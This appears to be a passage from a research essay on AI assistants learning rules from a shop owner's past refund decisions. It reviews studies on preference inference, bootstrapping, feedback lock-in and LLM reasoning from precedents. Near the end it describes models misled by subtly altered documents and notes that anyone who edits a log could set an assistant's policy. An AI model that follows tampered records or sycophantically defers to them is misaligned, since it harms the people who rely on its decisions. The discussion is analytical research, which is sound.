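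People may also still be finding out what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches someone learn by trial and error. If the observer can assume only that the person's mistakes become rare in the long run, it can learn which action is best by expecting the person to repeat their latest choice in the same situation. But they prove that under this assumption no method can reliably recover how good the other options are. With a stronger assumption about how the person learns and chooses, the observer can recover the values of all the options. So a new owner's log may eventually show what she does with late returns without showing how she would weigh lateness against a new consideration.

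*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared predictions from several models, including GPT-4o, with a large dataset of human decisions. The models predicted more rational choices than people actually made. They also assumed too much rationality when interpreting people's choices, as humans tend to do. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. An assistant with this tendency would look for a good reason behind entry 2 when the owner might have been in a hurry.

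*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a demonstrator acts on a goal close to their true one, with enough data the learned goal will work in new settings about as well as the demonstrator would. The guarantee doesn't cover people who always act the same way, because the method relies on some randomness in their choices to work out how strongly they prefer one action to another. For example, if an owner has refused every expensive item, the record doesn't show whether any of those refusals was a close call.

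### What a few questions can settle

If the log can't show which rule the owner was following, the assistant can ask her about cases where the possible rules disagree. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, did this with robots. In one of their examples, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to its distance from people. The robot works out from the demonstrations which features the person handled consistently. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about distance from people, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter. It then shows the person two movements that differ in their distance from people, asks which is better, and says which feature it is unsure about.

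In simulations, discarding the unreliable lessons beat standard methods of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with real users, this step and the explanations each helped significantly, and they worked better together. The shop's assistant could similarly tell the owner that it doesn't know how she weighs damage against a high price, then ask about a damaged, expensive item. But the robot started with a list of features that might matter, and its questions can't reveal one that isn't on the list.

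A system can also ask bad questions without anyone noticing. In *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, Tonni and Shahid (2026) examine a simple check in which the system shows the user one thing a rule allows and one thing it blocks. The rules in the study govern when an AI assistant may reuse something it remembers about a person. For example, someone buys a desk to fit a temporary workspace. The preview shows that the assistant may use this purchase to recommend a matching shelf, but may not conclude that the buyer generally likes pale wood. A rule limited to the workspace and a rule covering any furniture the person ever buys would both pass this check, so the preview doesn't show what the assistant will recommend for a new home.

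Six rules were possible for a one-off purchase like this. They differed in whether the assistant could mention the purchase when asked, and whether it could use the purchase for no recommendations, for the original task only or for any task. Tonni and Shahid listed every preview the system could show for the rule limited to the original task. In 36 of the 39 previews, all six rules would have blocked the blocked example, so it ruled out none of them. On average, a preview was consistent with 3.2 of the six rules, and no preview identified the right one.

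Three well-chosen questions, about mentioning the desk, making a recommendation for the workspace and making one for somewhere else, were enough to identify any of the six rules. When the person had stated an explicit preference, there were twelve possible rules, and a fourth question was enough to identify the right one. The questions that eliminated the most rules did not always answer what the user cared about. For an explicit preference, two such questions left it entirely open whether the assistant could make recommendations for other tasks, although asking about that directly would have settled it in one question.

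In a small pilot, 20 people chose a rule, saw one of the weak previews and predicted what their rule would do in two new cases. Ten of them got at least one case wrong or were unsure. Four people expected their rule to allow something it blocked, and four expected it to block something it allowed. None of the ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, while nine of the other ten did. The participants were the researchers' classmates and friends, and half of them finished within 41 seconds. Nobody saw a better preview for comparison, so the pilot doesn't show that better questions would have helped. Still, these ten people were wrong or unsure about rules they had just chosen from a short menu. The shop's owner never chose hers, so her approval of a rule the assistant describes to her may not mean much unless she has seen what it does in the difficult cases.

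The number of questions the assistant needs depends on how many rules it considers possible. If it considers only the three single-factor rules that fit the refund log, two questions are enough. It may need at least seven to single out one of the 70 rules that respect the direction of each factor, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 64 rules. With no assumption about direction, it would have to ask about all 14 remaining requests, because it could not infer any answer from the others. Tonni and Shahid's counts also rose when some permissions depended on others, reaching as many as nine questions with a fixed list, or seven if each question could depend on earlier answers.

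Learning the complete rule becomes impractical as the list of factors grows. With ten factors, even if the assistant knows which way each one counts, there are 252 kinds of request in which exactly five factors favour a refund. None of these is at least as strong as another on every factor, so the owner's answer to one doesn't determine her answer to any other. She might have to answer all 252 before the assistant knew her complete rule.

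A small set of rules makes the questions manageable, but the right rule may not be in it. If the owner refuses expensive items only when she suspects fraud, her answers about damage and price could still eliminate every rule but one, and the assistant would become certain of a rule she has never followed. The assistant needs to let her answer "it depends" and then ask what it depends on.

The assistant doesn't need to know her complete rule to deal with the next customer, though. The 70 rules agree on six of the 16 possible requests, and the assistant can handle those without asking. It can ask about any of the other ten when one arrives, and her answer will sometimes settle others too. She may be making up her mind as she answers, especially if she had never thought about damaged, expensive items before. If so, the assistant has given her a chance to knowingly make a new rule, but it hasn't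 discovered the rule behind her old decisions.

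## Would people want their past decisions repeated?

Suppose the owner's answers confirm that she refused the refund in entry 2 because of the price, and that she has turned down regular customers' expensive returns for that reason ever since. The assistant has correctly inferred her rule, but she may still not want it applied to the next customer. People make plenty of decisions they would rather not repeat, and an accurate description of their past decisions includes those too.

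### Formulas that outdo the experts they copy

The main evidence for repeating past decisions comes from psychology. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers fitted simple formulas to experts' judgments, a method called *judgmental bootstrapping*, and found that the formulas often made more accurate judgments than the experts.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist saw only a patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He then compared the ratings and the formulas with the patients' actual diagnoses, which he had not used to build the formulas.

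Twenty-five of the 29 psychologists were less accurate than their formulas. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The gain was small, but when Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

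A formula has no bad days, whereas a bored or tired psychologist may rate the same profile differently a week later. A little algebra separates what the formula gains from what it loses:

$$r_{\text{expert}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e.$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses, and $R_s$ is how closely a weighted sum can match the expert's ratings. $G$ measures how well those two sums agree, so it is high when the expert gives the scores roughly the right weights. $C$ covers anything the expert gets right that no weighted sum captures. In Goldberg's data, the typical formula gained about 0.07 because it applied the expert's weights consistently, and lost slightly less than 0.05 because it left out the expert's subtler insights.

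*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of this kind, covering 52 tasks from predicting bankruptcies to forecasting the weather. The formulas did better in 42 of the tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for the expert figure included zero.

The shop's owner might benefit in the same way. If she usually refunds damaged items but refuses a few on hectic Saturdays, an AI following a rule drawn from her log would refund Saturday's customers too, and she would probably be glad of that.

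However, the experts and formulas in these studies worked from the same information. The owner knows things that aren't in the log, such as how a customer sounded on the phone, and some of her apparent inconsistency may come from using that knowledge. The studies also had an outside fact to check against, such as a diagnosis or a bankruptcy, but no equivalent fact shows whether the shop should have refunded an expensive kettle. In the four tasks where the right answer was itself somebody's opinion, Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.03, with a margin of error far too wide to rule out a loss.

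It is also unclear how much the experts contribute to the accuracy of formulas copied from them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared formulas copied from experts and students with formulas that had randomly generated weights. In the random formulas, he fixed only the direction of each factor, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. He then measured how well each kind of formula's predictions correlated with the true outcome.

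| Task | Human judges | Formulas copied from them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of a shape, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

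Random weights did about as well as the copied ones, and equal weights beat both every time. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which factors to look for but bad at combining them. If the same is true of the shop owner, her log is most valuable as evidence of which factors matter and in which direction. Her exact trade-offs between factors may deserve less respect, though the assistant needs them to decide about a damaged, expensive item.

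### Errors that every decision shares

The term $G$ appears in both halves of Goldberg's algebra. An expert who gives the scores the wrong weights has a low $G$, and so does the formula that copies the expert. The method removes errors that vary from one decision to the next but keeps the constant ones. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if the judges share a misconception, the copy will have it too. His data also show that copying stops helping once most of the random error is gone. Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists cancelled most of their random error and gave a correlation of 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33.

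Many professional decision-makers make systematic errors. An analysis of bail decisions in New York City, summarised by ScienceBlog, estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting which defendants will misbehave if released. A program that copied one of those judges would make the same mistakes more consistently.

*A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a program of this kind built at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wanted to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview and to remove inconsistencies in how staff chose them. He studied how they made their choices, wrote a program to do the same, and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

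The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. It made women and people from ethnic minorities less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

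According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what the panel was already doing. Judged by how faithfully it matched past decisions, it was a success. It delivered the consistency that Franglen had hoped for, but it also made the discrimination consistent. The panel was not unusually prejudiced. About 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at another London medical school, so the editorial expressed concern about what was happening elsewhere.

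One advantage of the program over the panel was that people could read it. But many of the staff did not know what it contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. The Commission recommended that everyone involved in computer-assisted selection should find out what the program does, and that nobody should have sole responsibility for any stage.

If the selectors had seen the pattern in their own decisions, some might have been appalled and others might have defended it, but the applicants would have had a complaint either way. So even when people sincerely endorse their past decisions, that doesn't always justify repeating them, because the decisions may wrong someone else. The shop's owner can waive her own interest in a refund rule, but she can't waive the interests of customers she turns away because of their surnames.

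### What question were people answering?

Some records mislead simply because people made them while answering a different question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with made-up rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned anything with at least one of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

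One group of participants saw a photo or a comment and said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a violation if the participant had said any of the features was present. A second group read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then picked the features that justified their answer. Each rule had 2,000 items, and twenty people in each group judged each item.

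The people who only described the items produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should logically give the same results. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 for clothes and comments. It was widest for individual borderline items. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

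One possible explanation is that the second group knew what they were judging. The researchers told a third group that they were describing, for example, clothes for an office or a school, but a significant gap remained. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it broke it, did not remove the gap either. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that people who know they are accusing someone give that person the benefit of the doubt, because a mistake could harm them.

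Programs trained on the descriptions were also harsh, and reported violations where the second group saw none. Training on the descriptions reduced accuracy as much as throwing away at least half of the training data.

The shop could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the owner refuses refunds on used items, and the stockroom staff record whether each returned item looks used so they know where to shelve it. An assistant that combines her rule with their notes will probably refuse more customers than she would. Both the rule and the notes are accurate, but the staff weren't deciding whether anyone should get a refund.

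The study used paid online workers, invented rules and no real consequences, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a shop or a court. It also doesn't show that the gentler answers are right. Someone could argue that the first group saw the items clearly and the second group was too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct, though they think a system meant to reproduce human judgments should learn from judgments, which is hard to dispute.

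### Asking the same person again

Even when people answer the right question, they don't always give the same answer twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared repeatedly, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled so that participants were less likely to notice.

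The study covered 30 people in one experiment and 82 in another. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their minds; in the second experiment, they gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. On pairs that divided the participants, people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time across the two experiments. Earlier research on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others found that 8% to 20% of participants reversed their view.

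People who reversed a choice seem to have meant each answer when they gave it, rather than clicking the wrong option. In the second experiment, a message asked people to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

So if an assistant has only one entry on a hard question, there is perhaps a one in seven chance that the entry differs from the answer the person would usually give. Entries on easy questions are more reliable, but the assistant needs those least. Choices were also less stable when people took longer over them or found them difficult, which is another reason for the shop to record how long the owner spends on each refund.

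If the owner has a settled policy but applies it unevenly, the assistant can use Goldberg's remedy of collecting several decisions and following the majority. But Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models made significantly different predictions. This suggests that people may weigh the considerations differently from day to day, so that the policy itself changes. If so, an assistant that follows a six-to-four majority is making a firm rule out of a question the owner hasn't made up her mind about.

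Treating customers consistently would still be a reason to pick one answer and keep to it, but she could pick it by tossing a coin. Consistency gives no special authority to the answer that is more common in the log.

### When the reasons expire

Two weeks is short compared with the years that shops keep records. A rule inferred from old decisions can go wrong because the owner or the world has changed, and the log looks the same in either case.

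Suppose a shopkeeper refused returns on expensive items to stop people borrowing them for a weekend. She then starts putting a seal on every box that shows whether the customer has opened it. Her aims haven't changed, but she no longer needs the rule. Or she might grow tired of arguing with regulars and decide to accept the occasional loss, even though her circumstances are the same. A system would need to track both her preferences and her circumstances to catch both kinds of change. Today's agents may not keep up when users change their minds, but they can't do so at all unless some sign of the change reaches them.

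A long record makes an outdated rule harder to change. If the log contains 100 refusals from before the seals, the owner would have to approve 101 refunds before approvals outnumbered refusals. The assistant could give recent decisions more weight, but some kinds of request may come up only once a year, and for those it has only the old entries. It would be better to store the reason for each rule with the rule, so that someone who knows about the seals can see which entries they affect.

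### When the assistant writes the record

Once the assistant handles refund requests, the owner no longer decides them herself. Suppose she has decided ten requests about expensive items, refusing six and paying four. The assistant infers that she usually refuses, then refuses the next 90 itself and logs each one. The log now contains 96 refusals out of 100 decisions, and anyone who read it would think the rule was nearly universal, but the evidence about what she wants is still only her own six refusals and four approvals.

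The remedy is to record who made each decision and learn only from hers, but in practice the assistant's decisions get mixed in with hers. She may approve its refusals without reading them. She may also start to copy it after seeing 90 refusals go by without complaint, so that later decisions recorded under her name are partly the assistant's.

A rule can also prevent people from finding out that it is wrong. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced a version of this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, when they compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. They could see which released defendants went on to commit crimes, but not what the jailed ones would have done if released. Similarly, a shop that always refuses expensive returns never learns how many of the customers it turned away would have stayed loyal if it had refunded them.

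Sometimes following a rule produces evidence that seems to confirm it. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that certain diners are poor tippers, gives them less attention and gets a poor tip. If the assistant is curt with customers it expects to refuse, more of them will lose their tempers, and the owner will find it easier to believe that they deserved to be refused.

### Lock-in across many users

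Some researchers worry that the same loop could operate across whole populations. Companies train language models on what people write and prefer, people pick up ideas from the models, and the companies then train new models on those people's writing and preferences. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this could entrench existing beliefs until the alternatives disappear, which they call *lock-in*.

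Their mathematical model has one AI and $n$ users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user keeps making new, imperfect measurements. The AI forms its view from the users' stated beliefs, which it weights by $\lambda_1$, and each user weights the AI's reported belief by $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other side's belief as much as one's own. Each user treats the AI as an independent source, although the AI's report partly reflects that user's own opinion. The user therefore counts the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from the user's overconfident belief.

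On each trip from the users to the AI and back, the weight of a belief is multiplied by $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If that product is 1 or less, the fresh measurements win and everyone converges on the truth. If

$$n\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

the echo grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. Early errors then swamp everything that comes later, and the group becomes more and more confident in a wrong answer. With 100 users, a weight of just over 0.1 on each side is enough.

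For one owner and one assistant, $n$ is 1, so at least one of them has to trust the other's belief more than its own. This is more likely than it may sound, because developers often build assistants to defer to their users. If the assistant gives the owner's belief three times the weight of its own, the owner needs to give the assistant's belief only a little over a third of the weight of her own.

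Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal, including that people may notice a chatbot is repeating them, check facts elsewhere, or give less weight to one voice in a large crowd. The model concerns questions with a true answer, and the closest equivalent in the shop is a belief about what the owner wants, which she can correct in a sentence if somebody asks her.

They also ran a simulation with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was another copy that had learned its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions were varied at first but ended up close to one extreme. This result is less striking because no new evidence arrived, the instructions told the copies how far to trust the authority, and all of them were the same model. The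 simulation shows that such a loop can make opinions less varied, but it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three updates they could test.

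Other results were mixed. Over the whole period, variety on these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active individuals and controlled for other influences, all six measures suggested that variety fell after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not. They call the evidence early-stage, say they don't know why the drops happened, and accept that something else could have changed around the same dates. What people type into a chatbot also may not reflect what they believe. Someone who starts using it mostly for tax questions hasn't necessarily become more conventional about religion.

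Qiu and colleagues want AI companies to run randomised experiments, since the companies can vary what users see and follow them for longer. A shop could run a small version. The assistant could send a random one in twenty refund requests to the owner without a recommendation and record her answers separately. If her answers began to differ from the rule, that would show the rule was out of date, however many refusals the assistant had recorded. If they matched, she might still agree with the rule, or she might have learned it from the assistant.

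## How well do language models reason from past cases?

An assistant that turns the shop's log into a rule may keep applying it long after the owner has stopped agreeing with it. Instead of writing a rule, the assistant could keep her decisions, look up the ones most like each new request and decide by comparison, roughly as a lawyer does with precedents. This preserves details that a written rule loses and lets the owner see which of her decisions led to a refusal. But the assistant then has to judge which past cases are relevant to each request.

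### Deciding from the cases themselves

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, which they first posted in 2023, tested a simple version of this with both people and a language model. It has three steps:

1. **Retrieval.** A program represents the meaning of each case as a list of numbers and finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Selection.** A person or a model marks each of the 15 either as a precedent or as not applying, because it differs from the new case in some critical way. They don't have to say what the difference is.
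3. **Judgment.** The program takes the answer from the selected precedents, following the consensus if they disagree.

One task was to decide whether to keep or remove comments on three Reddit forums, and the correct answer was whatever the forums' moderators had done. The other was to rate how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale, and the correct answer was the average rating from people with similar experience of online abuse. For comparison, other participants made the same decisions using written guidelines, and so did the model, GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using past cases instead of guidelines.

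| Whose decisions | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games moderators | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus moderators | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole moderators | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen online abuse but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |

These are large gains, although the study was small. The result for people on r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments.

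After choosing their precedents, the human participants also gave a final answer, which didn't have to follow those precedents. In the four groups where past cases had helped, these free answers were not significantly more accurate than answers based on guidelines. So people could recognise which old cases resembled the new one, but lost most of the benefit when they were free to depart from them. On r/AmItheAsshole, the free answers were the better ones, beating the guidelines by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suspect that this forum's unusual tolerance of borderline comments contributed.

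Chen and Zhang call the stricter version "binding", but it is closer to presumptive standing, since participants could set aside any case that differed in a way that mattered. Their study is some of the best evidence for giving past decisions more than advisory weight, but they measured success by agreement with what moderators or raters had already decided. If a participant departed from the precedents because the moderators had been wrong, they counted that as a mistake.

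The same University of Washington group also worked on how to build a good collection of cases. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed the process that Caputo discusses. They tried it on legal advice, using 33 starting questions and six workshops with 20 legal experts. In one question, the head of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy the company needs. The experts considered which of five kinds of reply would be appropriate, from a content warning to a specific answer with facts, and named the features that affected their choice, such as where the company operated.

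GPT-4 then rewrote the question, changing one feature at a time. In one version the company's advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it separately, and in a third they shared it with the company. In the last stage, members of the public rate the replies and fix any generated cases that don't make sense.

Changing one feature at a time is an advantage over an ordinary log. The shop's two entries differ in damage, lateness and price, which is partly why so many rules fit them. But the paper describes a process and doesn't test whether a model with such a collection gives better answers.

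Both projects used versions of GPT-4 that are now long out of date. Chen and Zhang couldn't fit all 15 cases into one prompt, so the model judged each case separately, and they could test free final answers only on people. By 2025, researchers were giving models whole Supreme Court opinions, with a median length of about 17,600 words. Later work has mostly used legal materials to test the separate skills that reasoning from cases requires.

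### When no past case fits

A search for similar cases always returns something. If the shop has never dealt with a returned gift card, the search will still return the most similar refunds, and the assistant has to notice that none of them applies.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested language models on passages in which a US court cites an earlier case and states its holding. The holding was removed, and the models had to pick it from five candidates. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of six text-generating models, was right 88.2% of the time. Demir then added a sixth option, that none of the candidates was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir made this the correct answer by replacing the true holding with a similar one from another case. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly picked a holding in 37.8% of those passages, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 85.6%. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the other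 two models fell in between.

These are small, cheap models, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so the strongest current models may well do better. Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly picked a holding 30.1% of the time, but it also answered "none" for 26.2% of the passages that did contain the right holding, a mistake every text-generating model made less than 8% of the time. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations but sent more passages to a person.

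That would often be a good trade for the shop. An unnecessary question takes a minute of the owner's time, whereas a false match can lead the assistant to refuse a customer based on an unrelated decision. Presumptive standing doesn't prevent this, because it applies only once the assistant has found a decision that covers the case.

Lawyers have already had trouble with this kind of error. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should look for such citations, since a dissent, a district court decision and a controlling statute don't support the same kind of claim. Demir's test covers only part of the problem, because a model could identify every holding correctly and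 still not know whether the court that made it could bind the court deciding the current case.

### Precedent against sympathy

A model that has found a relevant precedent might follow it too loosely or too rigidly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already tried on 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the experiment varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

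Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded similarly, while the judges had shown the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to make the model more like the judges, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

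Posner and Saran count this against the model. According to a 2025 article by Norton and Rapoport, Posner and Saran think it is a strength that judges can depart from rules when following them would have bad results. They add that anyone who thinks GPT-4o judged better than the professionals must also think that students judge better than professionals. Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says by contrast that if the law compels a result she thinks will make a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it", perhaps with a footnote or a plea to the higher court to reconsider.

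In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner offered an explanation for this gap between what judges say and what they do. He said models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which may leave out what actually influenced the judges. He also described a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules without error.

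Ignoring sympathy is partly an advantage for the shop, because an assistant that gave way to every sad story would soon be giving refunds to the customers with the most persuasive stories. If the owner wants hardship to count, she can add it to the list of factors. The experiment also provides little evidence about presumptive standing. It shows that GPT-4o would ignore an irrelevant difference, but an assistant following a presumptive rule must also respond to relevant ones, and the experiment didn't include a difference that should have changed the result.

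In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid.

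Supplying precedents had little effect on these models, although it did affect people. This seems to conflict with *Judge AI*, in which precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. The models in the newer experiments may have been applying the stated rule so strictly that a precedent had little left to change. How much weight a model gives to a past decision seems to depend heavily on the rest of the prompt. Depending on its wording, an instruction such as "follow the owner's past decisions unless there is a good reason not to" may produce something close to a binding rule or something close to an advisory one, and a developer would have to test which.

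### Overruled cases and changed laws

An assistant that reasons from cases also has to notice when a case no longer counts. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later case explicitly overruled the earlier one. The models were given the full text of each later opinion and asked which case or cases it had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro named them all correctly 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%, while the other three models did so 33% of the time or less. Some wrong answers named only one of several overruled cases, some named a case that the opinion merely mentioned, and a few named a case that didn't appear in the opinion.

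The models still made mistakes when asked a yes-or-no question. When Zhang and colleagues named the earlier case and asked whether the later one had overruled it, GPT-5 correctly said yes 75% of the time and wrongly said no in 55 of the 236 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes only 42% of the time, mostly because it answered "unknown" in 131 pairs. Both models scored 100% when asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, but that can be answered from the dates alone.

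GPT-5 named the overruled cases 82% of the time for decisions since 1954 but only 35% of the time for those before 1882, although there were just 17 of these older decisions. A shop's log is shorter and in modern English, so it should be easier for an assistant to read, but the owner will probably never state explicitly that a new decision overrules an earlier one.

Courts often weaken a precedent without overruling it. Demir and Canbaz (*Validate Your Authority*, 2026) gave four models the paragraphs in which a later court discussed an earlier case, and asked what the later court had done to it. With five broad answers to choose from, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right for 79% of 239 citations. Always answering "limited or distinguished" would have been right for 65%. Gemini missed about nine out of 30 cases that a court had overruled or otherwise invalidated. Commercial services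 that employ legal editors to do this work also make many mistakes, and Demir and Canbaz built their dataset from a study of those mistakes.

Even a model that knows the rules have changed may apply the wrong version. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese court judgments issued after the new Civil Code took effect in 2021. The old law still governs many disputes about events before then. All nine models scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did.

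The models could usually tell which version of the law a provision came from, and they answered most questions about the timing rules correctly, but they didn't apply this knowledge to the cases. A mild hint about timing raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from no more than 15% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from under 3% to between 10% and 13%.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found signs of the opposite bias. GPT-5.2 got every question right on how contracts are formed, but scored 70% on ten questions about an area of Indian contract law that a 2018 amendment changed. The paper suggests that the models may rely too heavily on older case law. Ten questions are too few to establish that, but together the two papers give little reason to assume that a model will always favour the newer rule or always favour the older one.

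The shop could easily face the same problem. If the owner stops refunding late returns on 1 June, a customer who bought something in May may have a good claim to the old policy. The log should therefore record when each decision applies and which purchases it covers, so that the assistant doesn't have to work this out.

The entries also have to be genuine. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) asked models how one piece of EU legislation affected another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of these multiple-choice questions correctly from memory and 97.5% when given the correct documents. When the researchers subtly altered the documents, such as by changing dates or scope, its score fell to 14.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though the instructions allowed it to discount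 anything misleading. Larger models were often more easily misled than smaller ones.

The test is harsh, because a careful human reader might also believe a convincing forgery. But an assistant has even less chance of spotting a false entry in a private log, because it can't have learned the true version anywhere else. Anyone who can edit the log can set the assistant's policy if the assistant treats the log as authoritative.

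### Which differences matter?

Presumptive standing depends most on the assistant's ability to tell a relevant difference from a trivial one. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in language models, using the CATO program's factors for trade secrets disputes. They gave the models pairs of invented cases, each with four factors, and a diagram linking the factors to the broader concerns behind them.

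The shop's log illustrates the test. In entry 1, a regular customer returned a damaged item late and got a refund. Now a new customer, who is not a regular, makes the same request. Whether this difference matters depends on why the owner cares about regulars. Suppose she trusts them to be honest about how the damage happened. If the new customer has a courier's report confirming the damage, that meets the same concern, and the assistant can *downplay* the difference. If the customer has no such evidence, the assistant can *emphasise* it. The test counts a difference as significant if a lawyer could emphasise it but not downplay it.

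Six models did three tasks, each with 253 examples. All six scored 100% at listing the differences between two cases. The five reasoning models scored between 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 92% (GPT-5) at judging whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay a particular difference. They scored between 11% and 34% at finding every significant difference, and the one model that didn't reason before answering scored zero.

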